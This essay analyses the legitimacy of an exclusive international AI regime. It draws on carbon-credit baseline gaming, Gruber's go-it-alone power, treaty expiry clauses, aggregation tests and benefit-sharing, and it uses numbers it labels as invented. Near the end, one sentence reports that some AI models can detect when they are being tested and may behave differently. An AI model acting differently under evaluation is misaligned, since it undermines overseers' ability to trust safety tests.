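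Factories in Russia behaved similarly under a separate Kyoto scheme, in which host governments approved most projects themselves. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, describes Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss's study of four factories. At one plant, the waste rate for sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas, rose from about 2% to 16.9% after the plant began claiming credits. Russia had removed the safeguards at three of the factories and never applied them at the fourth. Kollmuss said the researchers could not prove fraud (The Daily Star, *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*), but the timing is hard to explain except as a response to the payments.

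The total damage is less certain. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, studied 12 CDM projects in China and Mexico. They agreed that the rules rewarded manipulation, but noted that the regulators had also kept baselines fixed while refrigerant production was likely to grow, so plants received no credits for some real reductions. They estimated that these uncredited reductions nearly cancelled the excess credits. The estimate depends on projections of what the plants would have emitted without the scheme, and it does not cover the Russian factories.

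Better information would not always have solved the problem. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, models a developer who can build a polluting plant and then ask for credits to clean it up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that emissions are 5 without the plant, 100 with it, and 10 if the developer cleans it up. A fully informed regulator would prefer that nobody built the plant. But once it exists, the choice is between emissions of 100 and 10, so the regulator pays for the cleanup. The developer expects this and builds. Warning the developer that there will be no credits has no effect, because the regulator would still prefer to pay once the plant exists.

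An excluded state could be in the regulator's position. If the leading states had already cut its chip supply before talks began, accepting the regime might be its best remaining choice. The leading states would not need to make a credible threat, because they would already have done the damage.

### Are states doing this with AI?

There is little public evidence that any state has worsened another state's position in AI to win support for an exclusive regime. The factories show that firms will exploit a baseline when doing so is profitable, but governments have other goals and face different pressures.

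US chip controls have probably made an AI race a worse option for China, but they began in 2022 for stated military and security reasons, when there was no exclusive regime for China to accept or reject. Washington has since loosened some of them without getting such a regime in return. Belfield's plan would use chip access as an incentive to join, but it is only a proposal, and its restrictions also have a safety purpose.

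The best evidence of a deliberate threat would be a government offering to lift a restriction in return for support for the regime, especially if the restriction hurt that government and brought it no other benefit. A restriction that the government would keep even without negotiations is more likely to have another purpose. Officials' statements are limited evidence, because the same sentence can be a threat or a forecast depending on whether the speaker controls the outcome. In 2011, the Chinese official Xie Fei said that without credit sales, Chinese producers would stop burning HFC-23. Some media outlets reported this as blackmail, but Xie told Meng, in *Struggle over “super” greenhouse gas*, that he was only passing on what companies had told him.

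Motives matter for blame, but a policy with an innocent purpose can distort the comparison as much as a hostile one. If chip controls lower an excluded state's race value from 56 to 40, the regime looks better to that state whatever the controls were for. The members may use the lower figure only if the controls are justified independently of the regime. If the controls prevent a real danger that the excluded state had no right to create, 40 may be a fair baseline. If they mainly protect the members' commercial lead, the members should compare the regime with 56.

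### Protecting the baseline

The simplest remedy is to fix the baseline at a date before bargaining begins, so that later threats don't count. The date also has to come before anyone expects the rule. Munnings and colleagues point out that the HFC-23 programme was announced in 2003 but used production data up to 2004, which gave managers time to increase output. Production at participating plants grew by 50% over the baseline period, compared with the 33% analysts had predicted, though refrigerant demand may explain some of the difference.

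An early baseline date creates other problems for AI. The states would have to choose between a date before the 2022 chip controls and one after them, and that choice could determine whether the regime is judged legitimate. The technology also changes so quickly that what a country had in 2022 is a poor guide to what it would have in 2032. Negotiators could instead project what would happen if the policies in force on the chosen date continued, but they would then have to agree on the projection.

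Another approach is to use a standard that the parties can't influence. Schneider proposed a strict benchmark for the waste gas that didn't depend on how much a plant had produced in the past. For AI, negotiators might use the chip access of similar countries that were not under pressure. But exceptions can let the parties influence the standard again. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* considered a waste rate of 1.0%, with 1.2% for plants that also destroyed gas from production lines outside the scheme. The panel realised that a plant might raise the waste rate on those lines from 2.0% to 2.5% to qualify, so it added conditions to prevent this. A security exception in an AI agreement would need similar care, because almost any restriction on chips can be described as a security measure.

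States could also agree not to impose new restrictions while they negotiate. This would protect the excluded states during the talks, but governments might rush to impose restrictions beforehand, and none is likely to promise to ignore a new danger. An outside body could review urgent exceptions if the leading states accepted its decisions.

Without such an agreement, assessors can still calculate the regime's benefit against baselines with and without its members' own restrictions. In the invented example, they would report that the capable excluded states gain 7.5 if the baseline includes the chip threat and lose 8.5 if it doesn't. The members would then have to defend the restrictions that account for the difference.

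## How the regime changes the alternatives after it starts

An agreement not to impose new restrictions during negotiations protects excluded states only until the negotiations end. Once an exclusive AI regime is running, it changes the alternatives people will later compare it with, even if nobody threatens anyone. For example, if engineers leave a country because it has no frontier work for them, that country would do worse in a race than before they left, which makes the regime look better by comparison.

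A new motorway can do the same to a railway. Some passengers switch to driving, the railway loses fares and cuts trains, and more people drive. Ten years later nearly everyone prefers the road, but the train service they compare it with is much worse than the one they used to have.

### Go-it-alone power

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber explained how founding an institution can harm states that later choose to join it. Gruber (1999), in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation*, disputed the view that voluntary cooperation benefits every government that takes part. He associated that view with Robert Keohane, who later wrote the legitimacy standard with Buchanan. Gruber's argument has four steps, shown here with invented payoffs for states A, B, C and D:

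1. Under the old status quo, each state gets 10.
2. A and B found a regime that gives them 13 each even if nobody else joins. C and D fall to 6, perhaps because trade and investment move to the members.
3. C and D can join and get 8 each. That is better than 6, so they join willingly.
4. C and D are now worse off than they were at the start. They can't return to 10, because A and B have no wish to go back.

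A and B have what Gruber calls go-it-alone power. They have it only because they gain from the regime even without C and D. If the regime gave them just 9 each without C and D, they would need those two states, which could preserve the status quo by staying out. A US-led AI regime that depended on Dutch chip-making machines would therefore lack this power over the Netherlands, though it might well have it over Kenya.

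A and B also don't need to want to hurt anyone. They would take their 13 even if C and D stayed at 10, whereas someone making a threat relies on the harm they threaten to do.

### Italy and Mexico

Gruber's book *Ruling the World* applies the theory to the European Monetary System and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), as Cafruny (2001) explains in a review with the same title.

The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, proposed the European Monetary System in 1978 and won over the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. Its exchange-rate mechanism limited how far members' currencies could move against one another. Gruber (2004) argues in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* that the system's architects could make the old status quo no longer a feasible alternative.

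Italy's experience seems to fit. *Creating Stability* (Aspinwall, 2000) describes how the burden of keeping exchange rates stable fell on countries with weak currencies. To keep the lira in line with the mark, Italy had to bring down inflation by cutting public spending and tightening control of the money supply. It asked for larger payments to poorer regions as compensation, failed to get them, and joined anyway.

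Britain fits less well, because it also had high inflation and a weak currency but stayed out of the exchange-rate mechanism until 1990. Aspinwall attributes the difference to domestic politics. Centrist governments favoured stable exchange rates and joined, while governments that depended on their left or right wings did not. If this is right, Italy's leaders may have joined because they wanted the system, not because they had lost a better alternative.

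NAFTA extended a 1988 trade agreement between the United States and Canada to Mexico. The political scientist Richard Rosecrance, in *Bigger Is Better*, writes that the Mexican president, Carlos Salinas, felt compelled to join because Mexico's exports might otherwise be shut out of the North American market. The National Interest's *Mexico and the Politics of Free Trade* calls Salinas, rather than President Bush, the driving force behind NAFTA. That is compatible with Gruber's theory, since the state that would lose most by staying out may be the most eager to join.

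The timing raises some doubt, however. On 1 February 1990, two years after the United States and Canada signed their agreement, Salinas still said publicly at Davos that a common market with the United States was inadvisable. Golob (2003), in *Beyond the Policy Frontier*, records the speech and attributes Mexico's later change of course to an outside shock combined with a crisis of legitimacy at home. Long (2014), in *Echoes of 1992*, traces the decision to the same Davos meeting and to changes in Europe. If those changes closed off Mexico's other options, the founders of the US–Canada agreement were not solely responsible for Mexico's lack of alternatives.

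In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance (2001) welcomed Gruber's insight into why states join institutions but rejected his explanation of why institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

None of these objections affects the logic of the four steps. Voluntary accession shows that a government thought joining was better than staying out at the time, but not whether it was better off than before the institution existed. If an excluded state accepted an AI regime's limits in return for access to the members' AI services, its signature would be weak evidence that the regime had benefited it. Buchanan and Keohane observed that weak democracies can end up with no practical choice but to join, and Gruber's model shows how this can happen without anyone coercing them.

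### What an excluded state could lose

An exclusive AI regime could weaken excluded states. Engineers who want to work on frontier models would move to member states, and students would have less reason to study the subject at home. Chips bought before the regime began would become obsolete. Much of the skill of training large models comes from having trained earlier ones, so a team that stopped for five years would fall further behind teams in member states that kept training, even if nobody left it.

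Dependence would also make the regime harder to leave. Once a country's hospitals, banks and tax offices run on a member's models, a government that leaves has to replace those models or risk losing access to them. Better services would create this dependence faster, because more people would use them.

A defender could object that this is how specialisation normally works. A country that imports all its cars loses its car engineers, and few people think the exporters have wronged it. The objection has some force if the country chose to import and could restart its car industry, but less if the exporters had forbidden it to build cars.

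Some trends push the other way. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, more than three years after the United States began restricting chip sales. Losing access to the best chips has therefore not left China far behind, though China has an unusually large AI industry of its own. Data centres can also be built quickly. By Finke's figures, the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows 12. A state that still had engineers, electricity and access to chips could rebuild its computing capacity within a year or so.

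Training a model of a given capability also takes less computing power over time. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold fall each year. At that rate, a country limited to training runs of 10²⁵ operations could match a model that takes 10²⁶ today in a little over two years, if it had access to the better methods. Open models also help, because they are only months behind the best closed ones, according to Abecassis and colleagues' figures.

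But members can use the cheaper methods too. Falling costs let an excluded state do more without necessarily bringing it closer to the frontier. The gap matters less to a health ministry, which needs a model that reads X-rays well, than to a defence ministry, which worries about how its systems compare with a rival's. The regime could also slow the spread of better methods by restricting open releases and publications. Excluded states would therefore probably fall further behind the frontier, though their everyday uses of AI could improve.

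### Passing the test without improving

In the invented table from the first section, the capable excluded states get a benefit of 70 from a race. A 20% risk of catastrophe reduces that to 56, which is still more than the 47.5 they get from the regime.

Suppose that after five years of the regime, these states have lost engineers, chips and experience, and their race benefit has fallen from 70 to 45. The race is now worth 0.8 × 45 = 36 to them. The regime is still worth 47.5, so compared with the race it now gives them a gain of 11.5 instead of a loss of 8.5. They would prefer the regime even to a perfectly safe race, which would bring them only 45. The regime now passes the test for these states, although it has not improved.

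The chip threat in the previous section lowered only the value of a race, because members would have carried out the threat only if the regime failed. Lost skills would hold a state back in an inclusive regime as well as in a race. If these states' benefit from inclusion also fell by 25, from 75 to 50, inclusion would be worth 0.92 × 50 = 46 to them, slightly less than exclusion gives them. The inclusive regime's total would fall from 207 to 184, below the exclusive regime's 190. A few years of exclusion could make exclusion look better than the inclusive regime that critics had wanted from the start.

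The last result assumes that an inclusive regime would not help these states recover. If it trained engineers and supplied chips, some of the loss would be temporary and would count as a loss from the transition rather than a permanent disadvantage of inclusion.

### Frozen, updated and counterfactual baselines

Someone reviewing the regime after five years could compare it with the race as it looked at the founding, the race as it would be if the regime ended now, or the race as it would have developed without the regime. The table shows the result under each baseline for the capable excluded states, with the race's risk held at 20% and the regime's value at 47.5.

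*Verdict after five years (invented numbers)*

| Baseline | Race benefit | Race value | Regime's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the founding | 70 | 56 | −8.5 |
| Updated to the present | 45 | 36 | +11.5 |
| Without the regime, if these states had gained ground | 80 | 64 | −16.5 |
| Without the regime, if they had fallen behind anyway | 55 | 44 | +3.5 |

A frozen baseline doesn't fall when outsiders are later threatened or weakened, but it goes out of date. After ten years of progress in AI, the regime might be worth 60 to these states, more than the frozen 56, even if they would have had 80 without it. The members would then get credit for progress that would have happened anyway.

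An updated baseline is the right one for a government deciding whether to leave, since it can't return to the founding date. But it is a poor basis for justifying the regime, because the damage the regime has done to outsiders makes it look better by comparison. Any regime that steadily weakened outsiders would eventually pass.

Asking what would have developed without the regime fits the race baseline's moral claim that people should judge a regime by the difference it makes. A defender who accepts that claim can't switch to the updated baseline later, because weakening the excluded states is part of the difference the regime made. But the last two rows show how much people could disagree about what would have developed. China might have gained ground without the regime, while a smaller country might have lost its engineers to California anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened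 in either case, and estimating it gets harder over time, as it did with Kennedy's forecast of nuclear proliferation.

Governments could make the estimate less arbitrary by publishing a forecast when the regime begins and listing its assumptions. Reviewers could later correct the assumptions that the regime does not affect, such as the cost of electricity, and leave the others alone. If a country's engineers emigrated because the regime had banned their work, reviewers would not lower the country's baseline. They should also keep counting the risk that a race would have led to catastrophe, since five safe years under the regime don't show that a race would have been safe. Some assumptions would be hard to classify, such as the price of chips or the speed of research, because the regime might change them, and reviewers would have to estimate by how much.

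### Review dates and expiry clauses

Another remedy is to make the regime end unless governments renew it. Finke surveyed eight treaties or pairs of treaties on weapons and the environment, and none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most of their exit clauses deal with a state that wants to leave early.

| Treaty | How it could end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
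| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | After about 14 years, any party could end it with two years' notice | Japan gave notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | A first term of 25 years, with a right to withdraw over extraordinary events | North Korea withdrew, though many states reject its withdrawal as invalid |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | No time limit, but a similar right to withdraw | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
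| New START (2010) | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | The parties extended it, Russia suspended its participation, and it expired |

In Gruber's model, a right to withdraw is worth less than it seems, because if C leaves, A and B still have their regime and C gets 6 rather than its original 10. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, one party's notice ended the treaty for everyone. An excluded state with that power could end the regime, though the engineers it had lost would not come back. The members of an AI regime would be unlikely to give every state this power, because the least cautious government could then end all the safety rules.

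General treaty law offers little help. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if, among other conditions, the parties did not foresee the change, and the gradual weakening of excluded states is easy to foresee.

Finke proposes a five-year term for an agreement that limits the computing used to train AI. During that time, a new organisation would draw up conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because an outsider with enough chips might build a frontier data centre in about that time, and the parties would need time to stay ahead of it.

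He designed these terms for an agreement among NATO members and China, not for an exclusive regime. For excluded states, five years may be too long. If the capable excluded states' race benefit falls steadily from 70 to 45 over that period, the race's value to them drops by 4 a year and falls below the regime's 47.5 after just over two years. By the first renewal, they would do better to accept the old terms than to let the regime lapse into a race, and the members would know it. They would be in a stronger position at a review after 18 months, but very short terms would give companies more reason to prepare for a race instead of adapting to the limits.

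Gruber observes that arrangements such as the European Monetary System leave considerable room for later changes. Flexible terms help excluded states only if they still have something to bargain with when the changes come up for discussion.

The NPT's first term ended in 1995. Under the treaty, a majority of the parties had to choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods, with no option to let it lapse. Some non-aligned governments wanted renewable 25-year terms, which would have kept pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. The parties instead extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote. In the same package, they adopted stronger reviews, a set of disarmament principles that included a test ban treaty by 1996, and a call for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Governments completed the test ban treaty on time, but it has never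 come into force, and the Middle East has no such zone.

The states that agreed in 1995 to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely faced different alternatives from those available in 1968. By then, many had given up any plans for a bomb and relied on the treaty for assurance that their neighbours had done the same. Their support is good evidence that they preferred the treaty to its collapse, but much weaker evidence that the original bargain had been fair to them.

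The extension also removed the only scheduled occasion on which the treaty's future could depend on what the nuclear powers had done. Reviews have continued, but the treaty stays in force even when they fail. But renewable terms might not have achieved much more, because non-nuclear states would have had to threaten to give up the treaty's protection, and the nuclear powers could reasonably have doubted that threat.

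An AI regime could avoid that problem by letting only the exclusion expire. The safety rules and inspections would continue, but the ban on frontier development by other states would end on a fixed date unless those states agreed to renew it. They could then refuse without losing the protection of the inspections. They would still need engineers and chips to begin frontier development, so the regime would have to let them do some research while the ban lasted, perhaps at supervised computing centres.

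## Better for the world or better for each party

Governments could agree on a baseline and its date and still disagree about whether an exclusive AI regime does better than that baseline, because the regime may be better for the world overall but worse for some states. A claim that the regime does better is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom.

### Four tests

An arrangement passes the aggregate test if total gains exceed total losses. The party-by-party test is stricter because no party may lose. If an arrangement passes this stricter test and at least one party gains, economists call it a Pareto improvement.

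In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging a change by whether the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off, even if no compensation is paid. Another approach gives priority to the worst off. Its strictest version ranks arrangements by how well the worst-off group does, while milder versions give that group's gains extra weight.

The table shows the results of applying these tests to the invented numbers. M stands for the member states, E for the capable excluded states, and P for the poorer states, which are the worst off under every arrangement.

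*Does the exclusive regime pass? (invented numbers)*

| Test | Against the race | Against the inclusive regime | Against the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher total | Yes (+22) | No (−17) | Yes (+38.5) |
| No group loses | No (E −8.5) | No (E −21.5, P −12.6) | No (E −7) |
| Winners could compensate losers | Yes (gains 30.5, losses 8.5) | No (gains 17.1, losses 34.1) | Yes (gains 45.5, losses 7) |
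| Worst-off group does better | Yes (38 against 32) | No (38 against 50.6) | Just (38 against 37.6) |

The exclusive regime never passes the party-by-party test, because the capable excluded states lose against every baseline. The inclusive regime passes all four tests against the race, with gains of 7.4 for the members, 13 for the capable excluded states and 18.6 for the poorer ones. In this example, the parties can escape the race without leaving any of them worse off, so exclusion can't be defended on the grounds that someone has to lose.

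When parties can transfer value freely, the aggregate and Kaldor–Hicks tests give the same result, since the winners can compensate the losers whenever total value rises. The results can differ when money is a poor substitute for what someone has lost, such as military security.

### Paying the losers

Compared with the race, the members gain 24.5, the poorer states gain 6, and the capable excluded states lose 8.5. If the members transferred between 8.5 and 24.5 to the capable excluded states, all three groups would be better off than in the race, and the regime would pass the party-by-party test.

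In practice the members would have to promise a little more, about 8.9, because these are expected values and the members could deliver only if no catastrophe occurred, which has a 95% chance under the regime. If the excluded states saw only an 80% chance that the members would keep their word, the figure would rise to about 11.2. Some of the value might also be lost in the transfer, for example if donated chips sat idle. The deal could still work if at least 35% of what the members gave up reached the excluded states.

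When the baseline is the inclusive regime, the members can't fully compensate both of the other groups out of their gains from exclusion, because they gain 17.1 while the other groups lose 34.1 in total. The members could repay the poorer states' loss of 12.6 and keep 4.5, which might win those states' support. But the capable excluded states would still be 21.5 worse off, and they would have lost potential allies.

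Defenders of the Kaldor–Hicks test often say that losers need not actually be compensated, because governments adopt many policies and people who lose from one will probably gain from another. That is reasonable for new roads or tariff cuts, but much less convincing for a regime that puts the same states on the losing side for decades. If the members keep all of their 24.5, the capable excluded states are still 8.5 worse off than in the race. Those states can still complain that they weren't compensated, and the fact that the members could have compensated them may strengthen the complaint.

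### The case for adding up

The best argument for aggregation is that an AI catastrophe could kill people everywhere. Barnett and Scher think that building superintelligence soon would, by default, lead to a loss of control and probably to human extinction. They list slower AI benefits among the drawbacks of the halt they favour, but think the halt is worth the delay. If every party had a veto, one state could protect some of its export income by blocking a rule that would save billions of lives.

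A danger that threatens everyone also makes aggregation less necessary, however. In the invented example, suppose that a catastrophe would destroy, besides the benefits of AI, *L* units of what people in the capable excluded states already have, including their lives. They would then prefer the regime to the race when

47.5 − 0.05L > 56 − 0.2L, so L > 57 (roughly).

That is only slightly more than the 50 units of benefit they get from AI under the regime, and most people value their lives far more than access to AI. If *L* is large enough, the regime would pass the party-by-party test against the race without any payment.

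The argument from extinction is weaker when the baseline is an inclusive regime. If a catastrophe would destroy a further 1,000 units, exclusion has a higher total than inclusion. But if that loss is divided equally among the three groups, the capable excluded states still lose 11.5 from exclusion and the poorer states lose 2.6. The members gain 27.1, so they could compensate both groups. Exclusion would pass the party-by-party test only if they did, though someone who cares only about the total would approve of it either way.

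### A reason for each party

A state that has to obey the regime can ask why it, in particular, should accept it. If the members tell a Brazilian minister that the regime increases the total benefit, they are telling her that other countries gained more than Brazil lost. No single being enjoys the members' gain and bears Brazil's loss. Philosophers have long made this objection to utilitarianism. As Steuwer (2021) explains it in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, utilitarians add up benefits and burdens as if they all belonged to one entity, and so fail to respect people as separate individuals.

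The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's alternative, contractualism, holds that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, with each person's complaint considered separately. In his best-known example, Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. However many viewers there are, none of them has a complaint as serious as Jones's, so he should be rescued.

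Contractualism doesn't give every loser a veto. On one natural reading, we should choose the option whose strongest objection is weakest. Suppose we treat each group in the table as one person. When the alternative is the race, the capable excluded states' complaint against the exclusive regime is 8.5 and the members' complaint against the race is 24.5, so this test favors the regime. When the alternative is inclusion, the capable excluded states' complaint against exclusion is 21.5 and the members' complaint against inclusion is 17.1, so it favors inclusion. But the strength of a complaint depends on more than the size of the loss. A given loss is usually more serious for someone poor, and the members' complaint is weaker if they had no right to the advantage they would lose.

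Buchanan and Keohane think an institution should meet standards "more demanding than mere mutual benefit". People care whether an environmental rule cleans the air, but also whether it shares its costs fairly. An exclusive AI regime would pass the party-by-party test if its members paid the capable excluded states just enough to make them slightly better off than in a race and kept the rest of the gains, but those states could still object to the division.

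### Is a lower risk of death a benefit to each person?

The regime's main benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe. If no catastrophe happens, nobody can tell whom the regime saved, or whether it saved anyone. Contractualists disagree about whether complaints in such cases should be based on each person's prospects before the decision (the *ex ante* view) or on the harms that people would end up suffering (the *ex post* view).

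Steuwer discusses a case from the philosopher Michael Otsuka in which a government can contain a deadly pathogen in two ways. If it uses the first, a man named Bob Johnson will lose his leg. The second will spread dust over 40 million Californians and kill exactly one, who has an unknown genetic predisposition. On the usual ex ante view, each Californian has only a trivial complaint because the risk to each is one in 40 million, so the government should spread the dust and let someone die to save a leg. On the ex post view, the death counts in full.

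Steuwer's answer depends on whether the victim's fate is already settled. The Californian with the predisposition is certain to die if the government spreads the dust, so that person has a full complaint even though nobody knows who they are. If a truly random roulette wheel in the sky chose the victim instead, nobody would face more than a tiny risk beforehand, and Steuwer would allow the government to go ahead.

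This disagreement matters less for extinction, because everyone would die together. If the regime cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 5%, it cuts each person's risk of dying that way by 15 percentage points. On either view, that is a large benefit to everyone, including people in excluded states.

The views can differ more for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity at random. Suppose the regime lowers the chance of such a disaster by 0.01 percentage points. Each person's risk of death then falls by one in 100,000, and an engineer might reasonably prefer keeping her career to that reduction. On the ex ante view, her complaint about losing her career could outweigh anyone's complaint about the extra risk. Someone who takes the ex post view would give the deaths more weight, but would still discount them because the disaster is unlikely.

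People who reject aggregation also have less reason to accept the argument from future generations, which greatly strengthened the case for a pause. Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* argues that scepticism about aggregation conflicts with the view that we have compelling moral reasons to focus on the far future. Each future person typically has only a very weak claim to our efforts to reduce catastrophic risk, and these claims look powerful only when we add them together.

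Compensation can also come after the harm. *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing* defends a principle under which everyone who benefits from imposing a risk shares the cost of compensating its victims, as in social insurance. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism fails to support compensation for victims. If a risk was acceptable to each person beforehand, it is hard to explain on that view why those it harmed have a special claim afterwards.

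Under the insurance principle, members of an AI regime would owe compensation if one of their systems shut down an excluded country's hospitals. But nobody could pay or receive compensation if humanity went extinct, so the members would have to offer something in advance for that risk.

### States or people?

So far the parties have been groups of states, but a government can gain while its citizens lose. For example, it might spend the members' payment on its police. A government might also lose prestige and military power under the regime while its citizens gain safety and cheap medical AI.

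Posner (2006), in *International Law*, examines global welfarism, the view that international law should advance the well-being of everyone in the world. Posner notes that separate states exist because people's preferences differ, and that their governments are imperfect agents for their people. A test applied to states is therefore a rough substitute for one applied to people. But applying the party-by-party test to eight billion individuals would be hopeless, since almost any policy makes somebody worse off. A workable compromise is to negotiate between states but check how the main groups within each state would fare.

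In "International Paretianism: A Defense" (Chicago Journal of International Law, 2013), law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach defend a state-based test, under which a feasible treaty must advance the interests of every state that joins it. No state has to sign a treaty, so a government that expects to lose from one will stay out. Posner and Weisbach were writing about climate change, and wanted negotiators to stop trying to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth through a climate treaty.

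An exclusive AI treaty signed only by its members could easily pass the "better for each party" test, because the test covers only the states that join. The test would protect excluded states only if the members needed their signatures.

Critics object that International Paretianism rewards the powerful. In the invented example, moving from the race to the inclusive regime benefits every group. But once the exclusive regime is in place, its members would lose 17.1 by moving to the inclusive one. To satisfy the test, the other states would have to compensate the members for that loss out of their own gain of 34.1, even though they might never have accepted the exclusive regime.

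Posner and Weisbach reasonably reply that an ideal treaty helps nobody if the necessary states won't sign it, so negotiators have good reason to offer every signatory some gain. But a good reason to accept the terms doesn't make them fair, as in Cohen's kidnapper example.

### What benefit-sharing would make good

The most likely form of compensation is a programme for sharing AI's benefits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes how rich countries and companies could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. Each would compensate an excluded state for some of its losses.

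| What members share | What it could make good | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, data and training for engineers | Some lost skills and local industry | The loss of frontier development, if members forbid its use for that |
| Access to AI systems | Lost medical, educational and business services | Dependence on the supplier |
| Money | Lost income | Lost military security and influence over the technology |

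Money is the most flexible benefit to share, because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. Access to AI is cheaper to provide but reaches fewer people than one might expect. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access. In January 2025, a year of ChatGPT Plus cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. Resources increase a country's independence the most, but they are also the most likely to spread dangerous capabilities or add a competitor to a race. A regime that excludes states for safety reasons would therefore be most reluctant to share resources, which are what the capable excluded states most want.

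Existing efforts to share AI's benefits are small. Dennis and colleagues found no scheme large or inclusive enough to be considered comprehensive and global. In 2024, the United States announced a partnership that pledged $100 million for AI access and training in developing countries. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI development could exclude billions of people from its benefits, and that AI governance lacks systematic ways to prevent this. The record of foreign aid is also discouraging, as only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

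Benefit-sharing can also give the members more power. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that existing imbalances of power and US–Chinese rivalry shape how AI's benefits spread. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could exploit a country's dependence on its AI. The state could also restrict trade in a technology and then offer to ease the restriction in exchange for concessions, so that the "benefit" only restored part of what it had taken away.

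Some forms of sharing would be harder to take back. Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, AI companies would commit to donating part of any profits above a very high threshold, and would do so before they knew whether they would reach it. Another proposal is for a public body to buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. If the excluded states controlled that body, they would own an asset that grew with the industry and would depend less on the members' goodwill. The dividends could cover lost income, but they would not restore a state's freedom to develop frontier AI.

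## Who specifies the baseline

Before the members of an exclusive AI regime could compensate excluded states, somebody would have to work out how much each had lost, which depends on the baseline. Somebody also has to set that baseline by listing the alternatives to the regime, estimating how each would turn out, and choosing which comparison settles whether the regime is legitimate. Advocates often make all three decisions at once, as Belfield did when he named three possible projects and ranked them himself.

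Listing alternatives takes some imagination, and estimating their effects takes evidence and expertise. Choosing which alternative to use as the baseline for legitimacy is a moral and political judgement. A chemist can estimate how many people a factory leak would injure, but has no special authority to say whether the town should compare the factory with a cleaner one or with an empty field.

Leaving an alternative off the list is the hardest mistake to correct, because nobody estimates the effects of one that isn't there. Omitting the inclusive regime helps the exclusive one just as much as ruling the inclusive regime infeasible would. Adding a poor alternative does less harm, since the estimates should show that it is poor, though a long list takes time to assess.

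### The people who know most

Buchanan and Keohane call one difficulty with their standard the "problem of factual knowledge". To judge whether an institution does better than the feasible alternatives, people need to know how it works, what effects it has and what those alternatives would probably do. Insiders hold most of this information, and they may hide it or release it in a form that outsiders can't use.

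Even governments have limited independent information about frontier AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. An American official who defended the regime might therefore be relying on figures from a company that profits from it. Those figures could also be wrong, because some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

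Buchanan and Keohane propose using "broad transparency" as indirect evidence that an institution solves a problem better than a rival would. Outsiders may struggle to judge that directly, but they can see whether the institution answers their questions. Under narrow transparency, information goes to whoever is officially entitled to hold the institution to account. That can entrench a bad arrangement, as when the World Bank answers mainly to its largest donors. Broad transparency also gives the information to people who dispute the institution's goals or think it answers to the wrong parties. It requires officials to justify controversial policies in public and give critics time to respond.

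Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if its officials persistently withhold what outsiders need. They compare this to buying a used car, where the buyer can reasonably infer that something is wrong if the seller won't let a mechanic examine the car.

They also expect scattered outsiders to know more than officials realise. One group might track chip shipments while another interviews former employees. Officials can't predict when somebody will combine these findings, so they have a reason to behave well. This works only if the outsiders' interests differ enough from the institution's. For example, an evaluator who needs a company's permission to run the next test is poorly placed to criticise that company.

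Openness is an imperfect substitute for proof, however. A regime's records can show how often its inspectors found violations, but nobody has records from an inclusive regime that was never built. Even if the members published everything they know, an inclusive regime might still have been better.

### When there is a good reason for secrecy

Frontier AI is a hard case for this approach because some secrecy is justified. A detailed report on whether a model can help design a pathogen might help someone design one. An intelligence agency that publishes what it knows about a rival's data centre may reveal how it found out. Chesterman notes that when the US government arranged to examine frontier models before their release in 2026, it made the scheme voluntary and kept the benchmarking process classified.

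If well-run and badly run regimes keep secrets about equally often, secrecy is weak evidence of which kind a regime is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all regimes are better than their alternatives. If 10% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones withhold information, a regime that withholds it has an 11% chance of being good. But if security concerns lead 90% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones to withhold it, the chance is about 49%, almost the same as the initial 50%.

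Buchanan and Keohane allow their presumption to be rebutted, so members could cite security in response. That would explain their silence, but it wouldn't show that the regime does better than the alternatives. Security is also a reason to withhold only some information. Members can publish the list of alternatives, their reasons for preferring one comparison, and most estimates of who gains economically without helping anyone build a weapon. If they refused to publish these, the presumption would apply in full.

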